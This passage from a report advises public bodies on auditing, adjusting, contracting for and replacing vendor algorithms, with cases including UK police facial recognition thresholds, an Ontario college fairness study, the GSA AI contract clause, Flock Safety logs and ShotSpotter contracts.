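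A low success rate on appeal is much harder to interpret. At one point in the Arkansas dispute, 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, according to Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the case. Most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. The algorithm was miscalculating hours for hundreds of people, but an official could have taken the low rate as proof that it worked. The appeals didn't reveal the error because nobody hearing them could examine the calculation. In Idaho, where a home-care formula cut some people's funds by as much as 42%, an official hearing an appeal would say that questioning the result was "beyond my authority and my expertise", according to a civil liberties lawyer quoted by The Markup. Appeal results are evidence about a tool only if the reviewer can go back to the original facts and reach a different answer.

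Slow appeals also distort the figures. Ross and Herman, reporting on private insurers in Medicare, quote a hospice executive who said appeals could take up to two and a half years for patients with three months to live. Those patients may never appear among the successful appeals, so a buyer should also count appeals that people abandon and appeals that end because the person died.

### A standing right of audit

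Complaints can reveal a problem, but finding the cause usually requires access to records. In Arkansas and Houston, people got some of that access by suing. In Barcelona, the agency volunteered its own records but had no right to the vendor's. A buyer can secure access in advance through a standing right of audit, which lets it or its appointed auditor examine the tool at any time without first showing that something is wrong. City auditors have used their own powers to examine gunshot detection systems in this way.

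The three cases suggest what that right should cover. In Arkansas, an auditor would have needed the exact rules the vendor had installed, to compare them with the designer's version. In Houston, an independent expert needed enough of the method and data to recalculate one teacher's score, and SAS could have provided these under a confidentiality agreement. Barcelona's auditor needed the platform's ranking rules and test results, together with logs of searches and of the candidates who did not appear. The right is of little use if nobody has kept the logs, so the buyer should specify how long the vendor must keep them.

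Using an audit right costs money, and a small council may never be able to afford a full audit. It could share one with other customers of the same vendor, or open its records to an audit that a research project pays for, as Barcelona Activa did. It should also consider when to audit, because the results can change over time. Galdón-Clavell points out that an audit in 2017 would have found a large gap between men and women, and one in 2022 a small one. A yearly check of a few figures, with a deeper audit after a major update or a run of successful appeals, would catch more problems than a single thorough audit at the start of the contract.

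## What a buyer can adjust without the vendor

A buyer that finds a fault often cannot fix its cause, because the vendor controls the training data, the training target and the model. But the buyer usually still makes several decisions about how the model is used, and it can often change them within days.

The council could change the threshold of its tenancy tool if the contract allows it. It could show the scores to housing officers but not to the team that takes tenants to court. It could spend less on false alarms by phoning households with middling scores and visiting only those with the highest. It could also put every household with an eviction notice on the visiting list, whatever its score. It could correct the scores after the software produces them, perhaps by adding points for tenants who speak little English.

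The council could also stop using the scores, either altogether or for one kind of case. Essex Police, for example, paused its live facial recognition cameras in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The force revised its procedures and then said it was confident it could resume.

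### Why a tool cannot be equal on every measure

Corrections to scores usually aim to make a tool treat groups of people equally. An imperfect tool cannot satisfy every measure of equality when what it is meant to detect is more common in one group than in another.

Suppose a tool catches half of the real cases in each of two groups, and half of its flags are correct in each. In group A, 40% of people are real cases, and in group B, 20% are. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

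| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 400 | 200 |
| Real cases flagged | 200 | 100 |
| False alarms | 200 | 100 |
| People who are not real cases | 600 | 800 |
| False alarm rate | 33% | 12.5% |

The false alarm rate is the share of people who are not real cases but whom the tool flags anyway. It follows from the other figures:

false alarm rate = sensitivity × [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV]

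Here p is the share of the group who are real cases, and PPV is the positive predictive value. If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV but different p, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the tool raises no false alarms or catches no real cases.

To lower group A's false alarm rate to 12.5% and still catch half of its real cases, the tool could raise only 75 false alarms in that group. Then 73% of its flags in group A would be correct, compared with 50% in group B. Raising the threshold for group A would not achieve this, because the tool would also catch fewer of the group's real cases. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) explains that Alexandra Chouldechova proved the general result for these measures, and that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar one for others.

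A buyer has to decide which measure matters most, based on what a flag leads to. If it leads to an offer of help, unequal sensitivity means that people in one group who need help are more likely to be missed. If it leads to an investigation, the false alarm rate matters more, because it measures how often the tool wrongly puts people under suspicion.

### Six corrections at an Ontario college

McConvey and colleagues tested how much a buyer can achieve by correcting scores. They used 168,550 records of new students at a public college in Ontario. The college buys a platform that builds prediction models automatically, and its advisers use the platform's risk scores to decide which students to contact.

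The researchers could not run the corrections on the college's live system, so they simulated the limits that a vendor's contract would impose. They trained a stand-in model on half of the records, then adapted six published correction methods to work from the model's scores, the students' groups and the known outcomes, without inspecting or retraining the model. One method also used the college's own data about each student. The researchers measured the results on 42,138 records that they had set aside.

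The table shows the effect of methods meant to even out results between international and domestic students. Missed students are those the model did not flag who did not complete the programme in the allowed time.

| Correction | International students missed | Domestic students missed | International students flagged | Domestic students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 44% | 8% | 24% |
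| One retuned threshold for everybody | 56% | 50% | 8% | 21% |
| A separate adjustment of scores for each group | 56% | 44% | 8% | 24% |
| Changing borderline predictions according to group | 58% | 38% | 8% | 29% |
| Reversing predictions with a high "bias score" | 55% | 44% | 9% | 24% |
| Changing predictions that seem to depend on group | 77% | 44% | 4% | 24% |
| A separate threshold for each group, aiming to flag half | 9% | 16% | 56% | 53% |

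Most of the corrections changed little or moved errors from one group to another. The last one caught far more struggling students, but only by flagging more than half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The list would include half of the international students who went on to succeed.

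Two methods were meant to equalise the share of students predicted to succeed in each group, but they favoured the group that already had the higher share. The researchers' versions of both methods assumed that the smaller group was disadvantaged and gave it more predictions of success. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students whom the model missed rose from 56% to 77%. In a support programme, a prediction of success takes a student off the adviser's list, so the correction left some struggling students without an offer of help.

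When the researchers instead favoured the group with the lower predicted success rate, the method that changes borderline predictions narrowed the gap from 16 percentage points to just under 9, but it also raised the share of struggling domestic students the model missed from 44% to 50%. The other method changed no predictions. McConvey and colleagues point out that neither rule establishes who is disadvantaged, which takes knowledge of the college and its students.

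Corrections for gender produced the clearest example of "fairness theatre", in which the figures on a dashboard converge while people's actual chances stay the same or get worse. The method that uses bias scores was meant to recognise successful men and women equally often, and it did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. The model then missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%. A manager who tracked only the chosen measure would have seen an improvement.

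The study covers one college, and the researchers could not check whether their model's predictions resembled those of the vendor's. They do not expect the exact error rates to apply elsewhere. But the arithmetic would apply to any vendor's tool, and so would the risk of a correction that assumes the smaller group is worse off. A buyer can guard against that risk by checking, before and after a correction, how many real cases the tool misses and how many people it wrongly flags in each group.

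### A police threshold raised and lowered again

British police search for unknown suspects by comparing an image, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, using an algorithm the ministry bought from Cognitec. The software scores how similar two faces are, and a threshold determines which photographs it returns as possible matches.

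The Home Office commissioned a test from Britain's national measurement institute, whose results appear in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images. For some searches the volunteer's own photograph was in the database, and for others it was not, so that any result was a false match. The columns on the right show how often searches of the second kind returned somebody:

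| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, 9.9% of searches for Black women returned a false match, compared with 0.1% for white women and 0.4% for Black men. Most false candidates belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the search image. The people at risk are those whose photographs the police already hold, since a false match may make one of them a suspect.

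A higher threshold reduces false matches for everyone but makes the remaining ones less evenly spread. The laboratory estimated who would be the top match if searches had the same demographic mix as arrests, about 1% of which are of Black women. With no threshold, every search for someone who isn't in the database returns a false top match, and 4% of these would be Black women. With a threshold of 0.70, that share would rise to 9%, but only 13% of these searches would return anyone, so the number of Black women falsely listed as the top match would fall from about four per 100 searches to about one.

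At a match threshold of 0.90, the false matches disappeared, but the software now found the right person at different rates across groups, in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

The Home Office had the first findings in March 2024, and ministers learned of the facial recognition bias that October, according to a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones (*Police*, 2026). Police chiefs learned of it in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed this a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. The police inspectorate gives a slightly different account, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective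 facial recognition helps*, in which the council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again that same month.

The council's documents show that the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14% at the higher setting. The police had reason to worry, because CCTV images are often much worse than the laboratory's photographs, so a true match may score too low to appear. But a possible match can be the wrong person, so the drop does not show how many correct identifications the forces lost. The inspectorate later found that forces often lacked the records to evaluate what the searches contributed to investigations.

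The public learned about the bias when the Home Office published the test on 4 December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had known for only about a week, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called disappointing. The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office says the police setting found the right person in over 99% of test searches, and in the laboratory's table only thresholds of about 0.80 or below reached that rate.

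The police relied on a different adjustment, a rule for handling matches. A trained operator and an investigator must both compare the faces, and the investigator must look for other evidence before acting. The police lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said forces had reissued training and were confident that these safeguards protected the public.

The inspectorate's report of November 2026 found that investigators did not always look for other evidence. In a related Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year, though the survey reached only 13% of eligible users, so the true share may differ. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only two forces had audited the correct number of searches, and 22 had sent an incomplete return or none.

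In January 2026, after a search of this kind, police arrested Southampton software engineer Alvi Choudhury over a burglary in Milton Keynes and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had compared the faces themselves, but acknowledged in writing that bias in the technology may have led to the arrest. The inspectorate could not be certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

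The police were still using the Cognitec algorithm in November 2026, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that its settings were known to be biased. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and says the new algorithm can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. In December 2025, the Home Office expected to begin operational tests early in 2026. It now plans to make the algorithm available to forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The inspectorate wants a national system in place by December 2027.

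### When adjustment is a remedy and when it hides a wrong target

Moving a threshold works when the scores rank people in roughly the right order but the cut-off is in the wrong place. The council can check this by looking at the households just below its threshold. In the invented results for the tenancy tool, lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 flags another 180 households, of which 12 lost their homes (about 7%). Of the 700 households still unflagged, 8 lost theirs (about 1%). The scores still separate higher-risk households from lower-risk ones below the original threshold, so lowering it would help if officers have time for the extra visits.

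If the tool predicts debt, and the 20 evicted households it missed all had small debts, their scores would barely reflect their risk of eviction. The 180 extra households would then include about four of them, no more than a random draw would. The officers would make 180 more visits and still miss 16 families. The council has to run this check against evictions it has confirmed, as in local validation.

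Setting different thresholds for different groups can make it harder to notice that a tool predicts the wrong thing. A hospital using the care-management score that predicted cost could have set a lower threshold for Black patients. More of them would have received extra help, which might have justified the change as a stopgap. But the software would still have ranked patients within each group by cost, so a very sick person who rarely saw a doctor would have ranked below a healthier one with large bills. The hospital's figures would have shown a smaller racial disparity, so it would have had less reason to press the vendor to change what the score predicted.

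The Ontario corrections had a similar limit. The college's records count students who transfer elsewhere as unsuccessful, just like students who fail. All six methods treated that label as correct, so even a perfect correction would have sent advisers to some students who were only transferring.

When the target is right but the model is weak, changing the threshold can only trade one kind of error for another, whereas a better model can reduce both. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the false match rate of Cognitec's algorithms, for the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 update to 0.5% in a 2024 version. The police could change their threshold in a few weeks, but not the version of the software they were using.

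A buyer that adjusts a tool while waiting for a better one should record which fault the adjustment compensates for, when it will review the change, and what evidence would justify reversing it. If the buyer raised the alert threshold, that evidence should include a sample of the cases that no longer trigger an alert, checked to see how many were real.

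## Getting the vendor to change the tool

A buyer can move a threshold or ignore a score, but only the vendor can change what the software predicts or replace the model behind it. Suppose retraining the tenancy tool would cost the vendor £80,000 and the council pays £60,000 a year. In the first month of a three-year contract, the vendor has little reason to do it. It has more reason if the contract obliges it to act, if the council's evidence would worry its other customers, if four other councils want the same change, or if the contract ends in three months.

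Evidence is most persuasive when the vendor can repeat the test. A complaint that the scores "seem off" gives a vendor nothing to check. The maker of the cost-based care score repeated the test before trying a better target. Epic's revised sepsis model is a weaker example of evidence changing a tool, because work on it began before the Michigan study appeared.

A renewal date helps a buyer only if it is free to let the contract lapse. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) sets out terms that protect this freedom in purchases by the US General Services Administration (GSA). Subscriptions do not renew automatically without the government's consent, and the vendor cannot make material changes to its terms on its own. The vendor must also keep providing the service during a dispute, so it cannot respond to a complaint by cutting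 off a tool that staff rely on.

### The GSA clause on language models

GSA has also written a standard clause for language models, numbered 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The official text is in GSA's memorandum RGO-2026-01, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA keeps updating that memorandum, so readers need a version from 28 September 2026 or later. The clause is a class deviation, a change to GSA's rules that its contracting staff must apply while formal rulemaking continues. Contracting staff can also add the clause to existing contracts, but they must give the vendor something in return.

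GSA's AI contracting clause sets deadlines for vendors to tell the buyer about problems and changes. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists most of them, and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the seven-day rule.

| Event | When the vendor must tell the buyer |
|---|---|
| The vendor plans a material change, such as replacing the model | 30 calendar days beforehand, in writing |
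| The model's developer announces that it will retire the model | Within 5 business days of the developer's notice |
| A material change makes bias, safety or performance materially worse | Within 7 calendar days |
| The vendor learns that it has materially violated the clause | Within 72 hours |
| A security incident may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |

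Thirty days is enough time for the buyer to run a set of marked questions on the new model and object before staff start using it. The buyer may get much less time when the developer forces the change. If a developer announces on a Monday that it will retire a model in 20 days, the vendor has until the following Monday to tell the buyer, which leaves 13 days. The vendor must then make its best efforts to provide access to the successor model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy this combination of notice, early access and their own tests, because a warning is of limited use to a buyer that cannot try the replacement.

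The government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. It may also suspend use of the model "at any time". The June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with performance problems satisfactorily. Suspension lets the buyer stop using the model while a correction is pending, without first having to prove a breach or end the contract.

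If the government terminates an order because of the vendor's failure, the vendor may have to pay towards the cost of decommissioning the system. The clause caps this payment at 25% of the order's value. On a $400,000 order, an agency that spends $150,000 on decommissioning could recover at most $100,000. The cap reduces the vendor's risk, but it also reduces the pressure on the vendor when a buyer threatens to leave.

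The clause also gives buyers some of the records they need to find faults. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a tool that searches documents or works in several steps must give users a summary of the steps it records and administrators an audit trail. The summary does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

### What the clause does not cover

The clause applies only to GSA procurements of language models and similar systems, and only when the model receives or produces government data. A scoring tool like the council's would fall outside it, as would most of the tools whose faults researchers have documented best, such as sepsis alerts and the care-management score. The clause also excludes AI that vendors use internally and products in which the language model is "incidental or ancillary", which might include the chatbot that came unrequested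 with GSA's maintenance software. A contracting officer can still apply the clause to such products, but has to think of doing so.

Several of its protections depend on the vendor's knowledge and judgement. The vendor initially decides whether a change is "material" and whether it has made the tool worse. The vendor also cannot report changes that its own supplier has not disclosed, so a buyer still needs to test the tool regularly.

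According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, the clause now excludes metadata and logs from the "data outputs" that belong to the government. Buyers that want full logs, for instance to analyse staff overrides, should ask for them in the order. If they want the vendor to fix a particular kind of fault, they should ask for that in the order too, because notice, testing and suspension do not by themselves oblige anyone to retrain a model.

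Vendors' main objection to GSA's AI clause is that it makes them responsible for models they do not control. Palantir called this "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" and asked GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). An association of federal contractors wrote that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop its developer from having people review content. Nvidia objected that the June draft would burden developers who publish models for anyone to download, even though those developers may never see government data.

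The objection is strongest for small firms. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*, on the March draft, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company uses another firm's model on click-through terms it cannot negotiate, yet the draft would have required it to vouch for that firm's compliance. PSC, a trade association of contractors, asked GSA for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens (PSC, 2026).

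GSA partly accommodated the vendors. The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and vendors can rely on subcontractors' attestations and existing audits to show that they have checked those subcontractors. But the vendor that signs the contract remains responsible even when it does not control the model. This can be hard on a small vendor, but the buyer has no contract with the model's developer and would otherwise have nobody to hold to account. The vendor at least chose the model and may be able to switch to another.

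Reactions outside the industry were more favorable. FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who welcomed the stronger power to suspend because AI tools "can often behave in unexpected ways". Critics still worry about how the government might use its testing power, because it may test for "unsolicited ideological content".

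### Terms that other buyers can use

The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, covers more kinds of AI than the GSA clause, including scoring tools, but excludes AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. It tells agencies to secure terms that let them monitor a tool's performance during the contract and that require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. The memorandum binds vendors only through the terms agencies write into their contracts. An agency buying a fraud score could cite it to justify requiring the same kind of notice that the GSA clause requires for a chatbot.

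In March 2025, a group of procurement experts supported by the European Commission updated its voluntary model contractual clauses for AI, which have a full version for high-risk tools and a lighter one for others. The full version largely follows the AI Act's requirements on matters such as documentation, data and human oversight, so a buyer can obtain by contract what the law will not require until December 2027 at the earliest. It also obliges the supplier to take corrective action when the tool does not conform to the clauses, which is closer to what a buyer with a misaligned tool needs than a right to be told about changes. The clauses do not cover payment or liability, so the buyer has to specify in the main contract what the supplier loses if it fails to correct a fault.

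Alongside its FactSheet, the GovAI Coalition publishes a template vendor agreement that cities can attach to a purchase instead of drafting their own terms. The template has no legal force until a vendor signs it, and a vendor with a popular product can refuse. The template helps because vendors get the same request from many customers and can agree to it once instead of negotiating with each city.

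GSA has a stronger version of the same advantage because of its size. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* explains that when GSA modifies its catalogue contracts as a group, vendors have 60 days to accept, and GSA can decline to extend the contracts of those that do not. A single council cannot make such a threat, but councils that buy through the same framework could ask the body that runs it to make the change a condition of renewal.

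Buyers can also combine their evidence. If five similar councils pool 250 evictions and measure a sensitivity of 60%, the true figure would be between about 54% and 66%. That range is less than half as wide as the one a single council would get from 50 evictions. Pooled results also make it harder for the vendor to blame one borough's unusual tenants or poor records. Councils should ask for the right to share test results when they sign a contract, and check that they have it before pooling.

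### What cities found in Flock Safety's search logs

Flock Safety, based in Atlanta, sells cameras that photograph the licence plates of passing cars. Thousands of American police forces use them, and many let other forces search their records, so an officer in one state can look for a car on cameras across the country. Officers have to enter a reason for each search, and the software logs it. In 2025, cities learned from these logs what outside forces had been using their cameras for.

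In May 2025, the news site 404 Media analysed a log from Danville, Illinois, that researchers had obtained through a public records request. The site found more than 4,000 searches by police around the country that appeared to concern immigration, listed under reasons such as "immigration" or "ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Days later, it reported that an officer in Texas had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. In October, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published records showing that his office had opened a death investigation into the foetus.

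Illinois restricts the use of licence-plate data for immigration enforcement and abortion investigations, and state officials demanded that outsiders stop using cameras in the state for those purposes. In June, Flock began blocking such searches of Illinois data and cut off dozens of outside agencies. In August, the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, said an audit had found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Flock then paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged that the company had communicated poorly and had not created separate permissions for federal users. Flock later labelled federal agencies and removed them from statewide and national searches, so a city had to choose to share data with each federal agency.

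Some cities left Flock anyway. Austin let its trial end in June 2025. Evanston and Oak Park, Illinois, cancelled their contracts in August. Flock took down most of Evanston's cameras, then put them back up, and the city had to order their removal again. Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended its contract in December after Flock had installed two cameras without the city's knowledge. Santa Cruz, California, followed in January 2026. In February, Mountain View, California, switched off its cameras and ended its contract after its police found that federal agencies had searched the city's data in 2024 through a national setting that the city had not approved.

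Denver used the renewal to negotiate instead. The city council rejected a contract extension in May 2025. In October, the mayor extended the contract for a few months on new terms, which cut off outside agencies' access and included a $100,000 penalty if Flock shared data with the federal government without permission.

Flock says each city owns its data and decides who may search it. It also says it has no contract with ICE and that local officers, not the company, ran the searches that caused the controversy. Flock points out that the searches came to light because its software records them, and that its cameras help police find stolen cars and missing people. The argument about city control is fair for a city that chose to share its data nationally without reading the logs, but it does not cover the federal pilots, which many cities did not know about, or Mountain View's national setting.

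Much of the problem in this case was misuse by officers in other forces, which a city would normally address by changing its own sharing settings. The problem was misalignment where the vendor's design or conduct gave outsiders access that the city had not agreed to. The problem was probably larger than the logs show, because an officer could enter a vague reason such as "investigation". It could also have been smaller, since a search labelled "immigration" might have concerned a violent crime.

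Cities got the evidence from the logs, but Flock made its largest changes when a state official, backed by a law, made demands on behalf of many cities at once. A single city should request the full log and check who can search its data at least once a year and before each renewal.

### A correction request

A buyer with evidence of a fault should put its request in writing, in terms that the vendor can act on and the buyer can check. Suppose the council has tested its tenancy tool on last year's 1,000 households, 50 of which lost their homes. Its request might read as follows:

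| Part | What the council writes |
|---|---|
| Finding | The tool appears to predict large rent debts rather than the loss of a home, which is what we bought it to predict. |
| Evidence | The tool flagged all 28 evicted households that owed more than £2,000, but only 2 of the 22 that owed less. We attach the anonymised cases and our calculations. |
| Change sought | Retrain the tool to predict whether a household will lose its home within six months, counting tenants who leave before a hearing. |
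| Deadline | Tell us in writing within 10 working days what outcome the tool now predicts. Give us a corrected version to test within 90 days. |
| Retest | We will run both versions on two other years of records that you have not seen. With no more than 120 alerts per 1,000 households, the new version must flag at least 60% of evicted households, and at least half of those owing less than £2,000. |
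| Consequence | If the new version is late or fails, we will stop using the scores, withhold fees as the contract allows, and not renew on 31 March. |

The limit of 120 alerts stops the vendor from passing the retest simply by lowering the threshold. The 60% requirement matches the current version's overall result, so the vendor cannot improve the figure for small debts by missing more tenants with large debts. If the council wants to protect a particular group, such as tenants who speak little English, it should set a minimum for that group too.

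The council uses two years of records because one year contains only about 22 evicted households with small debts. Even with 44 households, a tool that catches half of such cases on average would fall short of the mark by chance almost half the time, so the council could agree in advance to test a third year if the result is close.

The council should also make sure it can carry out the consequence. If the contract has no clause on withholding fees, withholding them might breach it, whereas the council can decline to renew without proving anything. If officers could not manage without the scores, the vendor will probably know, so the council should arrange a fallback before it sends the request. The June draft of the GSA clause required the government to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI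 Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. A request like this one could serve as that notice under any contract with a similar rule.

The vendor may reply that it built what the tender asked for. If that is true, the council will probably have to pay for the change. But if the tender asked for a tool to prevent homelessness, the council can point to that wording and ask the vendor to run the same comparison on its other customers' records.

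The vendor is also likely to offer to adjust the threshold, which would leave the wrong target in place. A vendor that relies on another company's model may say that it cannot retrain the model. The council should then ask what the vendor can change, such as its instructions to the model, the documents the model searches or the choice of model. The council should file any reply with the request, so that whoever handles the renewal knows what the vendor promised and whether it delivered.

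## Replacing a tool or ending its use

If the vendor does not correct a tool, the buyer may have to replace it or stop using it. Either can be difficult because of lock-in, meaning the costs and dependencies that tie the buyer to the vendor.

### Where lock-in comes from

For the council's tenancy tool, the sources of lock-in might look like this:

| Source | In the tenancy tool | What a contract can do |
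|---|---|---|
| Data formats | The vendor stores two years of scores and officers' notes in its own file format | Require a full export in an open format, and try it out every year |
| Rights to outputs and custom work | The council may not pass old scores, or features it paid for, to a new vendor | Let the council keep, share and reuse them |
| Links to other systems | The tool feeds its list straight into the housing records | Require documented connections that another product can use |
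| Staff habits | Officers plan their week around the Monday list | Very little |
| Lost in-house skill | The officer who used to review arrears by hand has left | Very little |
| Long contracts | The council owes fees for another 24 months | Allow the council to leave early at a stated cost |

Portability terms cover data formats, reuse and connections, and let a buyer take its data and work to another vendor. Buyers need to secure these terms before signing a contract. GAO reports that FEMA staff could not share the outputs of their damage-assessment model with other federal and state bodies because they had not obtained certain data rights when they awarded the contract. Officials on Maven, the Pentagon's imagery system, met for two days to discuss which rights they needed to keep future contracts competitive, and still wanted more training afterwards. The White House budget office now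 tells agencies to state in each contract what the government and the vendor each own.

Portability terms help less when a vendor has customized a tool over many years. TechnoLogic, a subsidiary of the public safety company SoundThinking, provides the New York Police Department (NYPD) with software for arrests, warrants, evidence and personnel records. TechnoLogic and its predecessors had been adapting the software to the department for 19 years when the NYPD renewed the contract for three more years, at about $43 million, according to SoundThinking (2025). The renewal may well be justified, but a rival would have to reproduce those adaptations for more than 35,000 users.

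Even with a complete export, the council would have to repeat its local validation and choose a new threshold, because a score of 70 from a new tool will not mean the same as a 70 from the old one. The old vendor will usually keep the model, even if it learned from the council's records. The most valuable records for the council to keep in its own systems are confirmed outcomes and officers' overrides, because it can use them to test any vendor's tool. Some officials GAO interviewed similarly thought that the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring algorithms.

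Contracts cannot preserve skills. According to GAO, eight programmes at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lost at least a fifth of their staff in fiscal 2025, along with technical expertise. The council could protect its own skills by having officers work without the list for a week each year. It would also get an idea of how well they manage.

### How New York's contract measured accuracy

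SoundThinking's best-known product is ShotSpotter, a network of outdoor microphones that police forces use to detect gunfire. Software flags sounds that resemble gunshots and calculates where they came from. A company employee then reviews the recording, usually within a minute, and decides whether to alert the police.

The NYPD's contract requires the system to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers. New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, from June 2024, sets out the formula:

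performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula leaves out whether an alert was correct. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, so its performance was 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. Another 165 false alarms that month would have raised the figure to 270 ÷ 300, or 90%. The auditors did not suggest that the company sent alerts to improve its score, and its staff dismiss most of the sounds the sensors pick up. But the contract penalizes a vendor financially for missing too many shootings and not for sending officers to fireworks.

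The result also resembles sensitivity, but it compares missed shootings that were confirmed with alerts that include many nobody confirmed. If 20% of the 105 Manhattan alerts were confirmed shootings, the system caught 21 out of 51, or 41%. Across the city, 20% was the best monthly rate in the eight months the auditors sampled, and 8% was the worst.

Officers cannot always confirm real gunfire, because it may leave no casings or witnesses. In June 2023, they responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), found that 47 were something else (5%) and could not classify the other 771 (82%). The share of alerts that were real shootings could therefore have been anywhere from 13% to 95%. The NYPD could have narrowed that range by recording which alerts detectives confirmed later, but it did not. The auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours that month on alerts they could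 not confirm.

Performance improved where the contract set a penalty. Manhattan had missed the 90% target in 30 of the 41 months to December 2022. The vendor moved and replaced sensors there, and every borough exceeded the target in the first half of 2023. The penalty was modest, a credit worth two weeks' fees for a borough that missed the target in two months of a quarter. A buyer that also wanted fewer false alarms could attach a similar credit to the share of alerts that officers find to be wrong.

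### Why New York stayed and Chicago left

The NYPD argued that confirmed shootings were the wrong test, because the tool was meant to help officers reach possible gunfire quickly, help victims and stay safe. The auditors found some support for this. Officers reached the scene of an alert in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about outdoor shots, and nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. But the time saved was far less than the five minutes that public figures had suggested.

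SoundThinking also thought that the audit used the wrong measures, according to Smart Cities Dive. The company says independent research has found that more than 80% of gunfire goes unreported. A 2016 Brookings study of Washington, DC, found that residents called 911 about only 12.4% of gunfire incidents. But that study used ShotSpotter's own data on gunfire, so any false alarms would have made the unreported share look larger.

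The comptroller's auditors advised the NYPD not to renew its ShotSpotter contract in December 2024 without a more thorough evaluation. The department replied that it could not complete one in time, although almost six months remained. It renewed the contract for three years at about $21.8 million. SoundThinking (2025), which makes ShotSpotter, cited an average accuracy of 94% in 2024, above the required 90%.

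Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract for ShotSpotter in August 2018, using the terms of a contract that Louisville, Kentucky, had put out to tender. It extended the contract in December 2020, eight months before it was due to end. The following August, the Chicago Office of Inspector General published evidence against the tool in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Police had responded to 50,176 alerts in 17 months, and 4,556 of those responses produced evidence of a gun crime, which was 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The inspector general also found that frequent alerts in some areas had changed how some officers perceived and treated people there.

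Chicago's contract, like New York's, required the vendor to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire. According to The Daily Line, city officials told the council that the system had exceeded its requirements, but the city had no process for checking how often it misled officers. A later police analysis, discovered by South Side Weekly, found that the system had detected only about 80% of shootings over 20 months. Police emailed the company about missed or wrongly located shootings at least 575 times in 2023, Type Investigations (2024) reports. The company said it consistently exceeded its commitments to the city.

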